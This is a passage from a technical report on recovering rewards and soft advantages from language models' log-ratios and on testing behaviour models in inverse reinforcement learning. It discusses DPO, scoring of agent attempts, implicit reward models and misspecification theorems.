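where c(x) is the soft value of the prompt. DPO assumes that people choose between responses by a softmax, so that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Since c(x) cancels, developers can skip the reward model and adjust the language model itself until its log-ratios predict people's choices.

Suppose τ = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowered the other's by 2. The implied difference in reward is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which predicts that people choose the preferred response 62% of the time. The prediction would be the same if training had lowered the preferred response's log-probability by 10 and the other's by 15, but then probability would have moved from both to responses that nobody compared.

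### From responses to tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, read the same formula one token at a time. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the earlier reward formula becomes

r(s, a) = τ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V_soft(s) − V_soft(s′)

When we add this up over a response, each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the end marker is zero, so the sum telescopes to

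Σ r(s, a) = V_soft(s₀) + Σ τ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

where s₀ is the prompt. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this is the DPO formula again. The training procedure doesn't change, but each token's log-ratio now has a meaning of its own, as the soft advantage of that token.

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each A or B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability at each step, and τ = 1. The reward, given at the end, is 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA or BB. The table shows the log-ratios of the soft-optimal model.

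| Response | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| AB | 0 | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 |
| BA or BB | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |

Each sum is the reward minus 1.24, the soft value of the prompt. The log-ratio is positive for a first A, even though no reward has arrived yet, because the best response starts with A. These numbers require no token labels, since the probabilities of the complete responses determine the token probabilities.

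The log-ratios don't show when the reward arrived. If the grader gave a reward of 1 for a first A and then 1 less for whatever followed it, the soft-optimal model would be the same. Such a change is called potential shaping, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that token-level DPO can represent any reward up to a change of this kind. They also note that searching for likely responses from a DPO model amounts to a search guided by values. In their experiments, a simple beam search, which extends several likely partial responses at once, improved on the model's ordinary output.

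### Tools and users that reply unpredictably

A language model that works as an agent doesn't write all of the text in its context. When it finishes a turn, a tool's output or a user's message follows, and the model can't fully predict either. The reward formula then contains the average of V_soft over possible next states, while the text continues from only one of them, so the soft values no longer cancel. The total reward becomes

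Σ r(s, a) = V_soft(s₀) + Σ τ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + Σ (V_soft(s′) − E[V_soft(s′)])

The last sum measures luck. It averages zero, but in a single conversation it can be large.

Suppose an agent with τ = 1 can answer from memory, for a reward of 0.5, or call a search tool. Searching earns a reward of 2 if the tool finds the right page, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each option with probability 0.5. Searching has a soft Q-value of 1 and the soft value of the state is 0.78, so the log-ratio is 0.22 for searching and −0.28 for answering. The log-ratio for searching is the same whether the reward turns out to be 2 or 0.

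The log-ratio is nevertheless the exact soft advantage of the decision to search. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this fact. The paper proves the reference-policy version of the recovery formula for random transitions, using the same one-state optimization as before, and concludes that an observer can score an agent's steps even though the two models alone don't reveal its rewards. An agent's developer may prefer a score that leaves out luck, because it evaluates the agent's choice given the information it had. Such a score is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the task succeeded, since that also depends on luck.

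Treating the whole conversation as one action also creates a problem for training. The ideal policy would then multiply the probability of each complete conversation by exp(reward/τ). In the example, 88% of searches would have to succeed, but the tool succeeds only half the time. Zhang points out that there may be no policy that can attain this target, because it changes outcomes that the agent doesn't control. An agent that copied only the target's action probabilities would search 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the soft-optimal agent. The gap between searching and answering, calculated with the formula, would then be 0.93 instead of 0.5.

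### When a trained model's log-ratios are exact

For deterministic text generation with a reward at the end, Zhang proves that log-ratios equal the optimal soft advantages under a demanding set of conditions. The training responses must cover every possible response, the model must be able to represent the optimal policy, the training method must use the correct constant c(x) for every prompt, and the training loss must reach zero. Each log-ratio then satisfies

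τ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = F(s′) − F(s), where F(s) = τ log E_ref[exp(R/τ) | s]

Here R is the final reward, and E_ref averages over the ways the reference model might continue the text s. No real training run meets these conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of just 20 tokens.

Zhang stresses that the theorem describes an exact fit and that the log-ratios of a partly trained model may be inconsistent with one another. In the two-token example, suppose training has corrected the second token after A but hasn't yet changed the first token. The log-ratios after A are right, at 0.57 and −1.43, but the first token's log-ratio is zero. The sums for AA and BA are then 0.57 and 0, which implies a reward difference of 0.57 instead of the true difference of 1. Someone who saw only this model couldn't tell that training hadn't yet adjusted the first token to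 reflect the value of a good second token.

When tool outputs are random, developers can still recover the advantages exactly by fitting the log-ratios directly to the optimal soft Q-values, but they must already know those values.

In large training runs, older copies of the model keep generating responses while training continues. Zhang's method penalizes departure from whichever copy wrote each response, so every copy has its own target policy. In the response-level version of the method, any two different copies have different targets for the same reward and temperature. Training produces a compromise between these targets, so the trained model's log-ratio against any one copy is not an exact advantage for that copy.

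### Training with clipping instead of a KL penalty

Many developers train language models with algorithms such as DAPO, which have no explicit KL penalty and instead clip the ratio R = π(a|s)/π_old(a|s) between the current model and the copy that generated the data. Once R leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction that training favours, further change no longer improves the training objective. Oh and colleagues argue that the recovery formula also applies to models trained this way. They show that if R stays in the range for every state and action, the KL divergence between the current model and the copy is at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 for ε = 0.2.

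The bound is correct, but it doesn't justify the formula. The formula requires a policy proportional to π_ref exp(Q_soft/τ), and a policy can be close to the reference without having this form. Suppose the reference gives three actions equal probability and their values are 1, 0.9 and 0. With ε = 0.2, the policy with the highest expected value inside the allowed range multiplies the three probabilities by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.013, well below the bound. Its log-ratios are 0.18, 0 and −0.22. Under the formula, the gap between the first and second actions would be almost as large as the gap between the second and third, but the true gaps are 0.1 and 0.9. Values of 1, 0.1 and 0 would produce exactly the same policy, so the log-ratios show only the order of the actions.

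A policy that maximizes expected value subject to a limit on the KL divergence would be an exponential tilt, with the temperature as the Lagrange multiplier for the limit. Clipping is a different restriction, and in practice it compares the policy with a recent copy rather than with the reference model. The comparison restarts with each new batch of data, so ten successive increases of 20% would multiply a probability by 6.2.

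Repeated policy improvement is a better reason to expect something like a tilt. As explained earlier, the log-ratio after one idealized improvement step gives the previous policy's advantages. After many such steps, the log-ratio to the starting model is proportional to the sum of the advantages at each step, apart from a constant for each state. With a single decision and fixed rewards, this sum gives the correct ratios between advantage gaps. Over many decisions, it mixes the advantages of every intermediate policy, and clipped algorithms only approximate these steps. For models trained this way, the log-ratio is therefore a plausible measure of how much training favoured a token, but not an exact advantage.

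Oh and colleagues assume that public models are close to the optimum of their training objective. They call this assumption "barely falsifiable" because developers don't usually publish full training details.

### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Oh and colleagues tested whether the scores are useful for agents that shop online, handle customer requests and use software tools. Their paper calls the log-ratio the progress advantage and leaves out τ, which doesn't affect rankings. For most models, the reference was the public base model, which had received no fine-tuning.

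The score compares a token with the soft value of its state, although it has been described more loosely as a comparison with the average token in that state. The soft value is lower than that average, so a soft-optimal model's own tokens have positive scores on average, and the sum tends to grow with the length of the text whether or not the agent is making progress. Averaging the scores over tokens avoids this.

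In one experiment, two models made eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks, and each scoring method selected one attempt. The table gives average success rates over the benchmarks.

| How the attempt was selected | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| A single attempt at sampling temperature zero | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Best competing scoring method | 33.6% | 55.8% |
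| Log-ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Oracle that finds a success if there is one | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The log-ratio closed about half the gap between the average attempt and the oracle. The competing methods included reward models trained on other data and measures of the agent's confidence.

The gains varied by benchmark. Success rose from 26.4% for the average attempt to 42.0% for Qwen3.5-9B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 34.5% to 48.0% for Gemma4-4B on airline customer service. On AgentDojo, which includes tasks such as email and banking, a single attempt at temperature zero succeeded more often than the selected attempt, by 48.5% to 43.3% for Gemma and 94.8% to 91.8% for Qwen. The two approaches tied on the fourth benchmark, which tests multi-turn tool calls.

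These results are also optimistic because Oh and colleagues chose how to combine token scores using the same tasks they report results on. They needed one rule to turn token scores into a score for each step, such as the mean or the minimum, and another to turn step scores into a score for the attempt. They tried 25 combinations of these rules and reported the best for each model and benchmark. The airline benchmark has only 50 tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by two points, and the best of 25 combinations will look good partly by luck.

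They also ranked the methods using one fixed combination for all the selection tasks. The log-ratio's average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, but the log-ratio still came first of eight methods, ahead of a 14-billion-parameter trained reward model at 3.38. This is only a partial remedy, because they used the same results to choose the combination. They report only ranks for this check, not success rates, and the text and the table's caption name different combinations.

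### Predicting success

The same scores can serve as a warning that an agent is about to fail. Oh and colleagues ran four models once on each airline task and on each of 114 retail tasks, then used the scores to predict which attempts had succeeded. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they asked a proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read each transcript and judge whether the agent had succeeded.

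| Task and model | Log-ratio | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma4-4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.840 |
| Airline, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.655 |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.682 |
| Airline, Olmo3-7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Retail, Gemma4-4B | 0.690 | 0.852 | 0.643 |
| Retail, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.678 | 0.899 | 0.610 |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.864 | 0.689 |
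| Retail, Olmo3-7B | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.670 |

The judge did much better on retail tasks for three of the four models. Oh and colleagues note that these tasks often depend on one final tool call, and the average scores of successful and failed attempts diverged only at the end. On airline tasks, where the agent and the user negotiate over many turns, the averages differed from the beginning.

The airline figures are imprecise. Qwen3-14B succeeded on only six of the 50 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general. With one combination rule for all eight rows, the log-ratio's average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, behind the judge at 2.00 and not far ahead of the 14-billion-parameter reward model at 4.12. Choosing the rule separately for each row therefore accounts for much of the log-ratio's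 apparent lead in this application.

One model's log-ratio can also score another model's behaviour. The log-ratio between Gemma4-4B and its base model scored the airline attempts of the two Qwen models with AUROCs of 0.754 and 0.727. In theory, this log-ratio gives each token's advantage if Gemma were to continue the attempt, which may differ from the token's advantage if Qwen continues.

Oh and colleagues also used the lowest-scoring step as their guess for where a team of agents made its decisive error. On the hand-built agent systems in this benchmark, the log-ratio was nearly as accurate as a model trained specifically for the task, though every method had low accuracy.

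### The effect of a substitute reference model

A base model is usually not the model from which reinforcement learning started, since developers first fine-tune it on example conversations. Let π_sub be the substitute and π_ref the true reference. The observer's score is then

log(π/π_sub) = log(π/π_ref) + log(π_ref/π_sub)

and the last term contains everything that the earlier fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning raised the probability of the token that opens a tool call from 0.1% to 50%, that token's score rises by 6.2, whatever the tool call is worth.

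To measure this effect, Oh and colleagues trained a model themselves so that they knew the true reference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on two puzzle games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes and every move works as intended, while in FrozenLake the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. The trained model made 128 attempts at each of 64 new puzzles, and they used the average log-ratio to select one attempt per puzzle.

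On Sokoban, scoring attempts with the true reference selected a successful one for every puzzle. Scoring with the base model instead was only 4.1 percentage points better than picking an attempt at random. Using the average of the base and final models' weights as the reference recovered about 60% of the difference between these two results. This is strong evidence that the log-ratio can contain a great deal of information about value in a small deterministic problem, and that using the wrong reference can obscure most of it.

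On FrozenLake, all three references improved on random selection by similar amounts and stayed far below the oracle. Based on the formula for total reward, this may be because a slip on the ice changes the outcome without changing the log-ratio of the preceding move, so an attempt can fail even when every move is excellent.

A test on WebShop agrees with the Sokoban result. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on WebShop with an explicit KL penalty, then scored eight attempts by the original model. Selecting attempts by this score gave a success rate of 38%, compared with 35% when selecting by the log-ratio between the original model and its base, 31% for the average attempt and 45% for the oracle. But the newly trained model had also been trained on the task itself, so the known reference may not explain the whole improvement.

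### Responses in different words

In a soft-optimal model, two responses to the same prompt that earn the same reward have the same summed log-ratio, however different their wording. This follows from the telescoping sum. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that models trained on preference comparisons can violate this equality badly.

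They compared two ways of computing a reward from the same language model. An implicit reward model uses the log-ratio, as in DPO. An explicit reward model applies a linear function to the hidden representation, the vector of numbers that the network computes for the prompt and response. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons with the same loss.

In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four expressions of agreement, and the rejected ones were four expressions of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, averaged over four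 language models. The implicit models therefore almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement.

The reason is that token probabilities must sum to one. Training that makes "Yes" more likely after a question must make other tokens less likely, and the probability of "Sure" falls the most if it was previously a likely reply. An explicit reward model has no such constraint. If "Yes" and "Sure" have similar hidden representations, raising the reward of one raises the reward of the other. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations. In that setting, the difference between the implicit rewards of two tokens that never appear in training stays constant, so accuracy on such tokens remains at 50% however long training lasts.

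The same weakness appeared, in a milder form, in experiments with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on general chat data. The implicit models usually did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses, and on new responses of the same kind as the training data. On responses from other domains, such as mathematics and code, they did about as well or better.

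Razin and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that an implicit reward model is worse because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognize them. They trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it generated no correct cycles. The log-ratio measures a change in probability, which can be large while the probability remains tiny. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and training adds 10 to its log-probability, the trained model writes it only once in about 45 million attempts.

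These experiments concern training on a fixed set of comparisons. The problem is probably smaller in reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for responses it generates itself and can learn that "Sure" is as good as "Yes" if it sometimes writes both. But wordings that the model seldom produces still get little feedback. A difference between the log-ratios of a common phrase and a rare one may therefore reflect how often each appeared in training.

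### Models with supervised training alone

Rafailov and colleagues claim more broadly that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. The claim would apply to a model that has only learned to predict human-written text and has never received a reward.

The statement holds for every policy with positive probabilities, even that of the diner who rolls a die, so we can't use it to infer what such a model learned. Suppose that 70% of the texts in a training set name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30% name Sydney. A model that reproduces these frequencies has a logit for Canberra that is 0.85 higher than its logit for Sydney. We can call this a difference in value, but the corresponding reward is only for writing what the training texts contain. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the implied reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

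The logits don't determine this reward, because each state's logits include an arbitrary constant. Adding 5 to every logit in the state that follows "Canberra" would not change the model's text, but it would lower the implied reward for writing "Canberra" by 5.

Supervised training yields informative values in one case, when the people who wrote the training text chose their words approximately as soft-optimal agents would. A model that imitates them has copied their policy, so the formula recovers their advantages. Someone who trained a model on the moves of strong chess players could read the moves' values this way, provided the worse a mistake was, the less often the players made it. These would be the players' values, and anyone reading them would need evidence about how the players choose.

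Probabilities from such training can still predict success. Across the eight task-model pairs in the table above, Oh and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.732 with the log-ratio, again using the best combination rule for each pair. The reference model's log-probability alone reached 0.695, and the trained model's alone reached 0.679. None of the reference models had gone through the final reinforcement learning stage, so a score can predict success fairly well without being an advantage.

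## Testing the behaviour model and the cost of getting it wrong

The recovery formula assumes a behaviour model, the rule that turns values into action probabilities. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy with positive probabilities is soft-optimal for some reward, so the agent's policy in one environment can't confirm that this rule is soft-optimality. To test whether the model is wrong, the observer needs something else, such as the reward, a second environment or control over the agent's options.

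### Measuring returns after a forced action

Suppose the observer knows the reward and can make the agent take a particular action. Nachum and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal agent's soft value equals the return it collects by following its policy, including the entropy bonus. The observer can therefore force an action many times, let the agent choose freely afterwards, and average the returns, adding −τ log π to the reward for each later choice. The difference between the averages for two actions should equal τ times the agent's log-odds between them.

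If the observer sends the commuter down the local road, she gets home in 11.27 minutes on average, because she sometimes takes Oak Street. The entropy of her later choice of street adds 0.58 at τ = 1, so the measured soft return is −10.69. The highway's is −12, and the difference of 1.31 matches her log-odds.

The observer has to include the later bonus when measuring the gap. Average driving time alone would give a gap of 0.73 minutes, and a soft-optimal commuter would seem to fail the test. A Boltzmann-rational commuter does fail it, because her log-odds at the first junction are 1 while the measured soft gap is still 1.31.

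The test can require many trials. If driving times vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the observer needs 1,800 forced trips on each road to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1 minutes. If τ is unknown, the observer must use one known gap to set τ and can test only the others.

A developer can run this test on a language model by inserting a token, having the model finish the response many times, and grading the results. With a KL penalty, the later bonuses become −τ log(π/π_ref). In the earlier two-token example, training had corrected the second token but not the first, so the recovered gap between the first tokens was zero. Forcing each first token would show a gap of 0.43. Oh and colleagues called their assumption that public models are near the optimum barely falsifiable, but anyone with the reward function, the reference model and τ could test it this way.

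An agent that passes the test in every state is soft-optimal, but passing in one state shows only that its choice there is right given how it behaves later.

### The soft Bellman residual

An observer who knows the reward but can't force actions can check the soft Bellman equation directly. For any proposed state values V, the residual is

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − τ log π(a|s) − V(s)

Nachum and colleagues prove that, for γ below 1, a policy is soft-optimal if and only if some V makes this zero for every state and action. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 equations and ten unknown values of V, which leaves 40 independent conditions that the policy must satisfy.

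In the commuter's case, both streets give the second junction a value of −4.69. At the first junction, the highway gives −12 + 1.55 = −10.45, and the local road gives the same value, −6 − 4.69 + 0.24 = −10.45. The Boltzmann-rational commuter's probabilities would give −10.69 for the highway and −10.37 for the local road, so no single value fits both roads.

With deterministic transitions, the observer can add up the equation along a path, and the values of the intermediate states cancel. For the commuter, total reward minus τ times the log-probability of the route must be the same for every route home, and it is −10.45 for all three. Nachum and colleagues show that the summed equation holds for any sequence of actions, including those the agent rarely takes.

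Real residuals will not be exactly zero. The soft Bellman update provably shrinks errors by a factor of γ, so if no residual is larger than ε, every recovered soft advantage is within 2ε/(1 − γ) of its soft-optimal value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2. When transitions are random, the observer should average over next states before squaring the residual, to avoid the bias described earlier.

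A small average residual is weaker evidence than a small maximum. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) reports that minimizing the ordinary Bellman residual works well only if the sampled states match those that the optimal policy visits. This test has a similar problem because, if the agent is far from soft-optimal, its record may contain few of the states that a soft-optimal agent would visit, so the average may miss the largest residuals.

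### Looking for a common solution in two environments

If the reward is unknown, the observer can watch the agent in two environments and check whether any single reward explains both policies. The check uses the same equations that identified the reward earlier, and it fails if they have no solution. With ten states and five actions, the 50 equations can fix at most 19 unknowns, which leaves at least 31 independent conditions for the policies to satisfy.

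The behaviour model places only one condition on the agent that moves between states A and B. At each step the agent can stay or switch. If A is more valuable than B, the difference in value lowers the log-odds of switching in A and raises them in B by the same amount. The sum of the two log-odds therefore depends only on the immediate rewards for switching and staying, so it must be the same at every discount factor.

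With τ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the original agent's log-odds of switching are −0.5 in A and 0.5 in B, which sum to zero. Suppose that at γ = 0.9 the agent still moved from B to A 71.1% of the time, but stayed in A 80% of the time. The log-odds would then be −1.39 and 0.9, which sum to −0.49, so no single reward would make both this policy and the γ = 0.5 policy soft-optimal.

The observer doesn't need to know τ for this test, but τ and the reward must be the same in both environments, and the observer must know both discount factors and both sets of transition probabilities. A failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one. Passing is weak evidence when there are few conditions. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent always passes in the two-state problem, because the value of A over B cancels from its log-odds too. When the probabilities are estimated, the equations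 never hold exactly, so the observer has to compare the mismatch with the sampling error.

### Removing an option

The softmax satisfies Luce's axiom, so in a single decision the odds between two options should not change when a third is removed. The agent with Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and τ = 0.5 takes the second action about six times as often as the third. If the experimenter removes the first action, the agent should take the second 86% of the time and the third 14%, still about six to one.

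This test can be run without knowing the reward or the temperature. It can detect an ε-greedy agent. If the agent's exploration rate stays at 10%, its odds of choosing the best action over another fall from 28:1 to 19:1 when a third action is removed. The test also detects the traveller who treats two identical buses as one option. She takes the car twice as often as either bus, but once one bus is removed, she takes the car and the remaining bus equally often.

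The agent itself must choose from the shorter list. If a programmer instead deletes an action from a neural network's output and rescales the other probabilities, the odds between the remaining actions stay the same by arithmetic for any kind of agent.

The test is also valid only for options in the decision being tested. If Oak Street closes, a soft-optimal commuter loses the bonus for choosing between two streets, so her use of the local road falls from 79% to 73%, even though both roads at the first junction remain open.

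| Test | What the observer needs | An agent that could pass without being soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Forced actions | The reward, τ, the discount factor and control over actions | One that errs only in untested states |
| Soft Bellman residual | The reward, τ, the discount factor and transition probabilities | One that errs only in states missing from the record |
| Common solution | Two known environments with the same reward and τ | A Boltzmann-rational agent in the two-state problem |
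| Removed option | Control over the options in one decision | A diner who rolls a die, and rolls again if it picks a closed restaurant |

### Measuring the error in a reward

The harm a wrong behaviour model does depends partly on how we measure the error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance that reflects how two rewards rank policies. For each reward, they find the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that differ from it by potential shaping or by redistribution over next states. They divide the reward they find by its length (the square root of that sum), unless it is zero. The distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two resulting rewards.

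The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. By Skalse and Abate's definition, two standardized rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, although they describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. The distance also bounds the harm from using the wrong reward. If a developer replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the loss in true reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance.

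Here, a behaviour model is called robust to a given mistake if the inferred reward is always within a chosen distance of the true one. The model must also meet this standard when it is correct, and must be able to explain every policy the agent might produce. The soft-optimal model is provably robust exactly when the agent behaves soft-optimally for a slightly distorted version of the true reward.

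### Why small mistakes can cause large errors

Their third theorem states that if an assumed model is continuous, as the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models are, no limit on the policy error, however strict, guarantees a reward distance below 1.

This is because a nearly indifferent agent behaves almost the same way whichever option it prefers. An agent with τ = 1 that repeatedly chooses between rewards of 10.001 and 10 takes the better option 50.025% of the time. Swapping the two rewards only lowers that option's share to 49.975%, but it reverses the ranking of policies, so the distance is 1. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, since both rewards are large and only their difference is small.

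The observer can usually recognize this situation, because the agent acts almost as it would with no reward. The theorem also requires the set of possible rewards to include every reward of some fixed length. If the observer knows that the standardized reward has a length between two positive limits before it is divided by that length, the theorem doesn't apply. In a finite problem, a small enough error in a soft-optimal policy then guarantees a small error in the reward, because the policy determines the standardized reward and varies continuously with it. The upper limit is needed because very large rewards all produce nearly greedy policies.

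The fourth theorem shows that if the observer assumes any discount factor other than the true one, however close, the model is not robust at any distance below 0.5. This holds for greedy, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents in every environment where actions affect the next state. Skalse and Abate explain it with an agent that can go straight to its goal or make a detour through another state. The following table gives numbers for their example, with a reward of zero for going straight.

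| | Reward for the first leg of the detour | Reward for the second leg | Value of the detour at γ = 0.9 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward 2 | 181 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves identically under both rewards, so we can't tell from its policy which is true. At γ = 0.91, one reward makes the detour better than going straight and the other makes it worse, and the two are a distance of 1 apart. Any reward the observer infers must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them. The observer's method is also ambiguous if we judge rewards at the true discount factor, γ = 0.9. Rewards of −181 and 200 also fit the policy if the observer assumes γ = 0.91, but at γ = 0.9 they make the detour worse than going straight.

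The fifth theorem gives the same result for the transition probabilities, and its proof uses rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose the highway takes 12 minutes on average, with heavy traffic on 20% of days, but the observer believes the figure is 21%. Behaviour reveals only the average, so it would be consistent with a penalty of 52 minutes in light traffic and −148 in heavy traffic. With those values, the observer would calculate an average of 10 minutes, and the highway would seem faster than the local road.

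### How much these theorems rule out

These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, so a single pair of rewards is enough to show that a model isn't robust. The pairs in the examples are strange. Reward 2 combines a gain of 181 with a loss of 200 for a net value of 1, and a travel time of −148 minutes is impossible.

Reasonable limits on the reward remove both reversals. If no reward in the detour problem can exceed 10 in size, an agent that values the detour at 1 when γ = 0.9 must value it between 0.9 and 1.1 when γ = 0.91. If a highway trip always takes between 0 and 60 minutes, the average at 21% heavy traffic is between 11.85 and 12.6 minutes, which is still longer than the 11 minutes the local road takes.

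Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards for this reason, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution, but is not enough by itself, because potential shaping that has no effect under the true transition probabilities usually changes the ranking of policies under the wrong ones.

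Errors in the discount factor or transition probabilities don't affect soft gaps, because the recovery formula contains neither. They affect ordinary advantages, but in a given finite problem a small error has a small effect, because the observer calculates the advantages from τ log π and never has to choose among the rewards that fit the policy. In the stop-or-go example, assuming a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 1 changes the ordinary gap by only 0.003. A wrong constant temperature changes only the scale, as explained earlier.

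Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They too construct a bad case. For any record of continuous actions, an agent can behave arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state and still have true reward parameters far from the inferred ones. But this agent's behaviour has to differ from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

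Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action curves downwards at a minimum rate c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the agent's policy and the assumed one. For a single choice between two actions with rewards θ and 0, with τ = 1 and θ between −3 and 3, c is about 0.045. If the average divergence is 0.001, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.21. Without a limit on θ, c would be zero and there would be no guarantee.

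Skalse and Abate object that this curvature condition is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which is rarely true. The two papers also measure error differently. If θ is 0.001 and the observer infers −0.001, the parameter error is tiny but the ranking is reversed. Which measure is better depends on whether mistakes between nearly equal options matter. Hong and colleagues also found, in gridworlds and a simulated lunar landing game, that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, including with data from real people.

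### Treating a biased agent as merely noisy

Human biases are often larger than the small deviations in these theorems. Chan and colleagues measured the effect of such biases with the simulated people described earlier. The observer had previously known each person's bias, but this time it assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with τ = 0.1. Inference became much worse, and for some biases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial probabilities. Using the wrong model affected inference far more than the type of bias did when the observer modelled it correctly.

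A wrong model can be worse than none because it can make the observer confident in the wrong answer. With the 64 possible rewards from before, an observer who gave the true reward a probability of one in a thousand would have a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for an observer who ignored the behaviour.

In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent plans at most four steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward because the more distant one is beyond its horizon. A Boltzmann-rational agent would go there only if the nearby reward were not much smaller than the distant one. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational therefore concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger, although the agent never considered it.

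Observers who knew the bias only approximately still avoided much of the damage. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the observer confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor. All these results come from simulations. Their Boltzmann-rational model also differs slightly from both models in this report, because it values a state at the softmax-weighted average of its Q-values.

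### Inferring the reward and the behaviour model together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot learn both the behaviour model and the reward from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They treat the behaviour model as an unknown "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, for example one that produces the same policy whatever the reward.

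Such a planner seems contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find three degenerate explanations that are close to the simplest possible:

- The agent has a reward of zero everywhere, and its planner ignores rewards.
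- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and maximizes its immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and minimizes its immediate reward.

A program that contains the true planner and reward can calculate the policy from them. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three explanations, so none of them can be much more complex than the true pair. The paper conjectures, with an informal argument, that the true pair is probably more complex than the explanations, because it must include details such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

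Reversing both the sign of the reward and the way the planner uses it adds almost no complexity either. A commuter who likes short trips and usually picks the better road acts exactly like one who likes long trips and usually picks the worse road. This holds in every environment, so studying more environments cannot resolve the ambiguity, though it can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping. The proofs concern deterministic policies, but the same reversal works for a softmax.

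Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone can't supply. They call these normative assumptions. Another approach is to learn the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this idea to Shah and colleagues, who tried it in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties.

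The problem is less severe for an artificial agent if its developer has kept the training reward and code. The developer can take a candidate reward and behaviour model from these records instead of inferring them from behaviour, then use forced actions or the soft Bellman residual to check whether training produced the policy that reward and model predict.

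## What recoverable advantages show about an agent's internal computation

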